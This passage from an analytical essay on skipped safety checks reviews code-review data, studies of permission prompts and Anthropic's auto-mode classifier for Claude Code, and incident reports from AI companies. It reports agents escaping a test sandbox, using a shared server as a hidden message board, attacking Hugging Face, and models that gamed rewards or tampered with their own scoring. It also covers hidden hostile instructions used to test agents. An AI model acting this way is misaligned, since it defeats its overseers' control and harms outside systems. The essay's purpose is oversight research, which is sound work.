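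The stable revert rate is less reassuring than it may seem. If engineers make three times as many changes and revert the same share, there are three times as many reverts, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the rate. Some defects also take months to surface, and engineers may fix a fault without undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. The company also did not assign review at random. It may have automatically approved its safest changes, in which case the stable revert rate would partly reflect that selection.

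By the end, AI reviewed 84% of changes, so most of the changes that no person read had probably still passed some kind of check. The study therefore can't separate the effect of losing a human reviewer from that of gaining an automated one. A team that dropped human review without adding automated review would have no grounds for expecting the same result.

He and colleagues review other research on AI-written code and find mixed results. Changes written by AI agents merge faster in some studies, but reviewers accept fewer of them. One study found that agents' code needed more rewriting later, while a controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to maintain. He and colleagues' own company is an unusually favourable case, with many new repositories and no limits on what engineers could spend on AI tools. It is also a single company, and it had a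 public target for output but none for review.

### From rates to risk

| Study | How researchers detected a skipped check | Out of | Rate | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Flight recorder | 175 take-offs by one crew | 98% | Causal, for one crash |
| NBAA | Flight recorders | 143,756 flights | 17.7% | Not studied |
| Werfelman | Observer in the cockpit | Over 20,000 flights | 49% | Correlation with errors |
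| Koppel and colleagues | Log of overridden alerts | Nearly 308,000 drug administrations | 10.3% | Possible errors described |
| van der Veen and colleagues | Observer on the ward | 5,793 drug administrations | 62.7% | Correlation with errors |
| He and colleagues | Repository records | Pull requests at one company | 32%, up from 11% | No rise in share of reverts |

The studies counted different things, so their figures don't show that nurses are less disciplined than pilots. The cockpit observers counted flights with at least one deliberate departure from procedure, the Dutch students counted every departure from ward procedure, deliberate or not, and the repository records show missing reviews that the company may have allowed.

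Used carefully, base rates can still provide the comparison with ordinary flights that accident reports lack. The NTSB cites its older study of major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In six of the ten take-off accidents, the crew had not started a checklist or had performed it badly. The problem seems less common on ordinary flights. In the cockpit audits, observers recorded checklist errors on 26% of flights, mostly before departure.

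If checklist errors occurred on 26% of flights that end safely, a flight with such an error would be about four times as likely to end in a take-off accident as one without ((0.60/0.26) ÷ (0.40/0.74) ≈ 4.3). At that rate, six or more of ten take-off accidents would involve a checklist error by chance only about once in 40 times.

The estimate is rough because the accidents are mostly older than the audits, the two sources may define a checklist error differently, and investigators look much harder for such errors after a crash. It also includes items that crews forgot, not just those they skipped deliberately. Airlines that keep recorder data could make a better estimate by comparing how often crews had to abandon a take-off when they skipped a particular check and when they made it. A software company could make the same comparison by joining its review records to its list of outages, if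 it knew which changes had caused the outages.

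## Permission prompts and the supervision of AI agents

A code repository records the finished change, but not what an AI agent did while producing it. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it proposes any code, and one of them could delete a database or expose a password without leaving a trace in the change that reviewers see. Permission prompts guard against such actions by asking a person to approve a command before it runs. Most published data on how people answer these prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

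### How a coding agent asks for approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that in March 2026 Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Work stops until the user answers. The person who gave the agent the task approves its actions, rather than a second engineer. If the night engineer tells an agent to restore the service, she also approves its commands, and no colleague sees them.

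Users can reduce the number of prompts by telling Claude Code not to ask again about a certain kind of command. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where its commands can't reach anything valuable, but someone has to adjust the sandbox whenever a task needs new access. Users can turn the prompts off completely, though Anthropic advises against this outside isolated environments. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March, leaves approval decisions to another AI model.

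Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this model, a classifier, decides. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, skip the check, as do edits inside the project's folder. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's requests and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter checks each of these actions, and a slower stage reconsiders those the filter flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

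Adding the slower stage reduces false alarms but lets more overreach through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the cases of overreach. With the slower stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the cases of overreach. If ten actions in every 10,000 were dangerous, the slower stage would remove about 800 false alarms and let through one more dangerous action. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

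In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. An engineer who approves actions herself should be better at this, since she knows what she meant. By default the classifier also blocks attempts to skip review, such as installing software on a live system, but a clear request from the user can override many of its blocks. An organisation can add rules that no user's request can override. Without such rules, auto mode mainly checks whether the agent is doing what the engineer asked, and her request may itself break the team's rules.

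### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

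The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the second trend, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate does not measure how often users catch a dangerous command.

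It is also uncertain whether experience changed people's behaviour. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Anthropic also notes that everyone started on manual approval, so part of the increase may come from people finding the setting they preferred.

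### Approval rates and careful reading

Anthropic's March account reports that users approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic infers that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't establish this. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The rise in the rate may also reflect a change in who still used manual approval.

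Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is a more informative figure. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, so users can judge it more easily than a line of shell code. But they may also reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

Surveys by university researchers support the suspicion that people often don't read the prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also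 read prompts carefully.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more. Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments suggest that developers who hear of problems that did little harm may feel safer, but the survey did not test this explanation.

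For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these self-reports are accurate, approving routine prompts without reading them carefully might do little harm.

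### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August test suggests that people notice dangerous requests less often than they think. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

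| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. Having the testers check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the total blocked only to 89.6%. They blocked six of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Presumably the commands the classifier allowed often looked harmless to people too.

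Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the experiments on rare events, in which people grow less cautious after a run of harmless outcomes. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to make the swap. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

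Fatigue during the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine. An engineer working on her company's customer database has more to lose and might read more carefully. The experiment shows that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but its 13.6% catch rate may be a poor estimate of how often engineers catch one at work.

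### Other tests of auto mode

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, for example if users kept manual approval for riskier work.

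Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead each of three Claude models with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent read, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks, so this test shows little about what the classifier adds.

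There is also some evidence from outside Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The experiment compared approving each action, leaving the decision to a model, and writing rules in advance. Written rules stopped the least overreach. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them when the action came up, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. This supports Anthropic's doubts about human approvers, but it doesn't confirm how much better Anthropic's classifier performs.

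### Inattention and deliberate bypass

A user who approves a permission prompt without reading it has formally passed the gate, like a colleague who signs off on a change without looking at it. Deliberately turning the prompts off is a bypass only if the team's rules require them, and many people who use Claude Code have no such rules.

According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, and 62% of all users had at some point either used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

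| Measure | Figure | Behaviour behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who approved a dangerous command | 86% | Inattention or misjudgement |
| Developers who often approve some kind of action without close review | 64% | Inattention, by their own account |
| Sessions that start with prompts off | 25% | Deliberate choice, which the team may or may not allow |
| Users with a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Deliberate choice, which the team may or may not allow |
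| Prompts that users approve | 97% | Unclear |

None of these figures measures breaches of a team's rules, because Anthropic can see a setting but not whether an employer allows it. So the 25% is a poor estimate of shadow autonomy. It includes people working alone on hobby projects, who may turn off every prompt without breaking any rule. It leaves out engineers who keep the prompts on but approve commands their team forbids.

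People who are tired of prompts may also turn them off. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were wearing its engineers down and pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely. If Gusto had only stopped them from turning prompts off, the engineers could have kept approving prompts without reading them. Fewer, clearer prompts might have helped with both problems.

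### Whether a person should approve every action

In its February study, Anthropic argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It thinks such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people mainly need to be able to step in when it matters. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, takes a similar view. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he expects people who approve agents' actions to go from good work to poor work "pretty quickly". He compares them with hospital nurses, who answer every alarm on their first day but after weeks of false ones eventually miss a real emergency.

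Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so its logs record when an agent acted on behalf of a named person, who remains responsible for the result. Investigators can then distinguish the agent's commands from the engineer's. Logs don't stop a bad command, so Amazon also limits what each agent may do. Someone also has to read the logs. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

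In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) object that companies rely on users for safety without giving them the means to supervise agents. They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she understands what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. A pause button, for example, is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. A user in that position risks becoming what they call a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she could not have prevented. The same objection applies to Brandwine's approach if the responsible engineer never had time to look at what her agent was doing.

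The evidence comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the group, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass the test. The scientists noticed the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps. They had the expertise and time to do so, which many engineers lack when a prompt interrupts them. But the study covers agents doing research tasks, and it did not measure whether more time or authority helps people stop dangerous commands.

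Passi and Singh don't want a prompt before every action, because that would make agents much less useful. They want builders to add friction at carefully chosen points, and employers to give reviewers training, time and the authority to stop the work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But because auto mode is the default, users have to remember to switch it off for such work unless an administrator has already disabled it.

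The security researcher Johann Rehberger fears that companies will drop human oversight just because nothing has gone wrong yet. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his warning that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Rehberger takes the idea from Vaughan's work on Challenger. He argues that AI companies treat language model output as reliable even though the models don't consistently follow instructions, and that each use without incident makes people less careful.

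Auto mode partly fits this description. In March, Anthropic offered it as a preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August, the company announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions. Anthropic made these changes openly and published test results, so the company did not rely only on a lack of accidents.

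But Anthropic's standard of comparison shifted, a little as NASA's did when engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who read every prompt carefully. In August, it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a fair way to predict how the new default will affect such users. None of the tests described here included a reviewer with few prompts, time to read them and the authority to refuse, so they don't show how well such a reviewer would do.

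## Incident reports from software and AI companies

The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had little at stake, but staff in the following cases, from 2022 to 2026, were working on real systems, and some had the authority to stop. At xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, a change or a test reportedly went ahead without approval from a colleague or a board. At Cloudflare, engineers sent a change to every server at once instead of in stages. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff saw warnings and decided that the work could continue. A person who judges a warning acceptable may be entitled to make that judgement, even if it is wrong, unlike someone who skips a required approval.

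### Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company said the change broke its policies and that someone had circumvented its code review.

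This incident happened at the same hour as the night engineer's case, but xAI did not mention an outage or other emergency. It also did not name the person, give a motive or explain how they got past the review. The case is still the clearest bypass among these incidents, because xAI says that its process required a review and that someone avoided it. But xAI had an interest in blaming an individual, and outsiders cannot check whether that person acted alone.

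xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The promise suggests that the existing review was a rule staff could ignore, unlike Google's deployment check, which refuses unreviewed code unless someone uses the emergency flag. xAI also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone can comment on them. Publication may help outsiders spot a bad instruction, but it does not stop an employee from installing one.

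*XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*, an article from the minor outlet All Global News, describes this as the second unauthorised change to Grok that xAI had acknowledged. The first came to light in February 2025, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

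Two such changes in three months suggest that xAI did not prevent further unreviewed changes after the first. They do not show that skipping review was a habit, since different employees may have made them for different reasons. But users noticed these two because Grok's answers were public and strange, and would probably have missed an unreviewed change that only made Grok a little more polite.

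### An early GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review powerful new models before the public could use them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4 without the board's prior review.

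Microsoft changed its answer, which is a reason to take Kokotajlo's account seriously, although he heard about the missing approval secondhand. The change also shows that a large company may have a poor idea of what its teams have released. Its first spokesman may have only repeated what he was told.

The public record does not show whether the people who ran the test knew they needed approval. A team might reasonably think that a board for major releases does not cover a small trial in one country. In HSE's terms that would be a mistake, which a clearer rule could prevent. If the team knew the rule and went ahead because approval would take too long, it was a violation. There is no public evidence that an earlier test skipped the board, so the case shows only one decision.

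### Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its coding agent Kiro work on a problem in a live system, and a service went down. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, summarising a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people, says the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called it brief and said it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

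Two gates might have stopped the agent, Kiro's default request for authorisation before it acts and a second person's approval. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, from Cord Cutters News, reports that significant changes normally need several reviewers, but the agent inherited the engineer's excessive access and never triggered that requirement. This report is weaker evidence than Amazon's statement about permissions because it is a minor site's retelling of the newspaper's story.

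Amazon argues that the outage was a user's error rather than the AI's, because a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool or with a command typed by hand. Such a role does give any tool or person the same access, but an agent with an engineer's permissions still lacks her caution, so using one may have made the outage more likely. The user's error and the AI could both have contributed, since someone set the permissions too wide and an agent then used them.

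Whether anyone bypassed a gate depends on what the engineer knew. If nobody had noticed that the role was too broad, the missing approval resulted from an error. If the engineer knew that the agent could change the live system alone, and the team's rules required a second person, the engineer gave the agent shadow autonomy. It is also unclear whether someone approved Kiro's request without reading it or had changed the default so that Kiro did not ask.

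Amazon said it had since added safeguards, which press accounts said included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. If peer review was only a custom until then, the engineer may not have broken a rule. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon would also require less experienced engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off for changes made with AI. That report is disputed, so the sign-off rule is best treated as unconfirmed. Amazon responded to the paper's coverage of outages on its shopping site by saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said the cause was again a user's error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far.

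The parties also disagree about whether there was more than one outage. Three Amazon employees told the Financial Times that an earlier outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Without a public log of either event, an outsider can be confident of only one outage.

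### Cloudflare's faster route

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and normally releases new software in stages, so that a fault appears on a few servers before it can reach the rest. According to the company, on 5 December 2025 its engineers were releasing a change in stages to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, so the engineers switched the tool off using a configuration system that updates every server within seconds.

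Switching off the tool exposed an old bug. For about 25 minutes, errors affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The engineers were trying to protect users quickly, as in Luu's story of the slow database service, but unlike the person in that story, they do not seem to have broken a rule. Cloudflare allowed staff to use the fast system for configuration changes, and turning off a test tool probably looked less risky than installing new code.

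Staged release therefore did not cover configuration changes, although they could take websites down just as the changes it covered could. Telling engineers to follow the rules would not have prevented this outage, so the company had to extend staged release to configuration changes.

Cloudflare already had reason to do so, because on 18 November, less than three weeks earlier, a faulty configuration file had spread quickly through the network and caused a larger outage. Cloudflare was reviewing the fast system when the December outage happened. Formosa Plastics was in a similar position in April 2004, when its staff were still discussing how to redesign the emergency air hose two months after the first release. Three weeks is a short time to rebuild a system that a whole network uses, but Cloudflare could have restricted the fast system while it worked on a permanent repair. It did halt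 changes to its network after the December outage.

### Errors and safeguards switched off by design

AI companies published several reports in 2026 about agents that attacked outside systems during tests. Many of the failures in these reports were not bypasses, even when a safeguard was missing.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's assessment, the instructions stated that its Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The error recurred, and nobody is known to have opened the connection deliberately. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic missed it in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

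Anthropic and OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the tests as a matter of policy. Their public products block many requests for help with hacking, so a test with those blocks in place would measure the blocks as well as the model's skill. Switching off a safeguard is not a bypass when the person who decides to do it has the authority to make that choice.

The choice still makes the remaining gates more important. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Because the other layers were off, one wrong setting there was enough to allow an incident.

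Rasmussen's point about layered defences applies here. The people who switched off the model's safeguards could rely on a sealed environment, and the people who set up that environment may not have known how much depended on it. Anthropic now wants its partners to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, rather than assume it is.

### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

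In OpenAI's best-known incident, in July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The incident involved both safeguards that were off by design and staff decisions about warnings. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, lists several occasions when staff noticed beforehand that something was wrong.

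| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving messages for one another, and disallowed internet access | No response recorded |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | Investigated, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An agent-made account with full control of a shared server | Took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
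| 7 July | Repairs in place | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Stopped the test, then blocked it entirely |

The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, after the restart. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Better detection addresses only the first of these failures, and on 27 June detection worked. A monitoring tool raised the alarm, and the on-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym test. They also learned that agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

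A plausible innocent explanation is that agents in the test are told to attack software, so signs of an attack are normal while it runs, and a responder who stopped it at each one would never finish it. Vaughan found the same difficulty at NASA, where engineers took repeated damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The responders needed to know whether the agents were attacking the intended target, which was not the shared server.

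Even a slight suspicion would have justified a pause. Suppose that an unnecessary stop loses one day of work, and that letting a real break-in continue loses 100 days. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 1%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's actual losses were also much larger than those from a brief pause. It had to rebuild a compromised computer cluster, and later stopped all work with the research model mainly responsible. A responder who stops a run only when a break-in seems likely will therefore let too many runs continue.

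It is uncertain whether stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion two weeks later. Agents had taken administrator rights on the server on 26 June, and a thorough search might have found the accounts they had created. Without that search, agents in later runs could still have used the accounts. Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the server unavailable.

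OpenAI's staff restarted the tests two days later, after blocking the weaknesses they knew about and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The repairs had dealt with the server but had not changed the agents' habit of looking for ways around their limits. Leveson and Turner criticised similar repairs in the Therac-25 case.

The people in charge of the response apparently did not know about that habit. OpenAI says that neither the message board nor the importance of the agents' communication was apparent to them in early July. Yet one team had seen agents using the board in late May, and responders had described it on 27 June. Vaughan called this kind of failure structural secrecy. Staff had the information, but it did not reach the people deciding whether the tests were safe to resume.

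None of these decisions was clearly a bypass. OpenAI has not cited a rule that required the on-call staff to stop the run. It did not promise to define what must trigger an escalation, or who may halt an experiment, until after the incident. The staff on 27 June seem to have used discretion the company had left them. OpenAI has since adopted a rule on pausing work after an alert.

The company also says its current monitoring would have caught the agents' activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. It made that estimate when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if its recipients had acted differently from those on 27 June.

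The responders' reasons for deciding as they did are unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. They may have thought the danger was small, worried about delaying the test, or doubted that they were allowed to stop it. Each reason would need a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such signals, and admits in hindsight that some early ones could have led to a faster response.

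### Warnings from staff

According to a September 2026 New York Times report republished by DT Next, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the July incident because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards in response.

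The Times had seen messages, so the warning is fairly well supported. The claim that nothing followed comes from anonymous employees. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that each time the company dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said that OpenAI recognised a need to move faster, had slowed some development and was strengthening security in its tests. His reply does not directly address the account of the emails. OpenAI's technical report supports part of what the employees said. In it, the company acknowledges that one important kind of monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning, had focused on internal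 coding rather than research tests.

In this account, the executives declined to add a new gate rather than skipping an existing one, citing the schedule. Rasmussen's model predicts this kind of pressure, but one email exchange cannot show how often OpenAI put schedules ahead of safety. Later that year, it also put safety ahead of its schedule. In September, the company paused training of its most advanced models, and then decided not to release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its own researchers had raised.

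In a November Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, three people said that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test models. They said that employees did not always test the changes for security problems and that the company did not review the tools regularly. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

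The word "often" is evidence that the employees repeated the practice, but the report does not mention a rule requiring a security test. If there was no such rule, they had no gate to bypass, though their practice could still be dangerous. An engineer might open a connection in a sandbox to get one experiment working without thinking about the next team, which would assume the sandbox was still closed. Nobody has publicly linked such a change to the Hugging Face intrusion.

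Outside researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in the official reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of security. They responded quickly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. If employees' warnings stall in the same way, an employee with few connections may conclude that reporting is useless, even when the right engineers would have acted.

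In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, the three say that OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, and warn of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and that it agrees with their safety recommendations.

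The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, if colleagues believe the dismissed employees, they may be less willing to report the next skipped check. Outsiders would then hear of fewer problems and might mistake that for improvement.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left the company that autumn. In an essay in The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI tends to fix safety problems only after they appear. The repairs of early July fit that description. Robinson's opinion is informed, but it does not establish how OpenAI handled the many warnings that never became public.

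### Flagged training environments at Anthropic

Anthropic's case concerns a check on training rather than on tests. Its models learn partly by attempting tasks in reinforcement learning environments, where software scores each attempt and rewards success. If the scoring has a loophole, a model can learn to exploit it, so Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty environments, and a person decides whether each flag is right.

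In its August post, the company reported that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company gave no number or dates, and it did not say whether the reviewers misjudged the environments after looking carefully or cleared the flags without much thought.

Even a careful reviewer can wrongly dismiss a few flags. Suppose the monitors flag 1,000 environments, 100 of which are faulty, and a reviewer judges 95% of each kind correctly. She will clear five faulty environments and hold up 45 sound ones. If almost every flag she sees is a false alarm, she may also become quicker to dismiss them, as people did in the experiments on rare events. Anthropic would need to publish how many flags its reviewers dismissed, and how many of those dismissals were correct, before anyone could tell carelessness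 from ordinary error.

By spring 2026, Anthropic's reviewers were also short of time, and the company was creating environments faster than its system could check them. The software company that He and colleagues studied had a similar shortage of reviewers and let more changes through without human review. Anthropic instead froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month in April, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass it again before it was used in training again.

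During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use. That is a high share for tasks already in training, and it suggests that earlier checks had missed many problems. But the problems ranged from loopholes that reward cheating to tasks that did not work, so not every flagged environment was dangerous. Anthropic does not say when the wrongly dismissed flags occurred, so it is unclear whether the new process reduced such errors. The company says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

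To study why faulty environments matter, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments known to reward or allow cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This makes it plausible that dismissing a correct flag can do harm, although training on 80 faulty environments is much heavier exposure than training on a few that slip past a reviewer.

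In August, Anthropic suspected that flaws in training had contributed to its incidents. Its later assessment was more cautious and found no single cause for the biased reasoning that led one model, Claude Mythos 5, to conclude that the real internet was a simulation. This tendency did not become more common during training, which suggests that the model was not learning it directly from the training environments. The dismissed flags are therefore evidence that the gate let problems through, but their connection with the incidents remains a hypothesis.

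The company had acted on a warning earlier in the year. In February its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. They discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments before anyone outside the company could have been harmed. This response is a useful contrast with the events of 27 June at OpenAI, though the comparison relies on each company's own account and the February signs may have been easier to interpret.

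### Repetition and single decisions

Most of these cases provide too little evidence to support a theory of drift, which requires showing that a group did the same thing more than once and gradually came to accept it.

| Case | Did a known rule require the check? | Earlier occasions on record |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, by the company's account | One, three months earlier |
| Microsoft | Yes, according to a former OpenAI employee | None |
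| Amazon | Unclear | One, which Amazon disputes |
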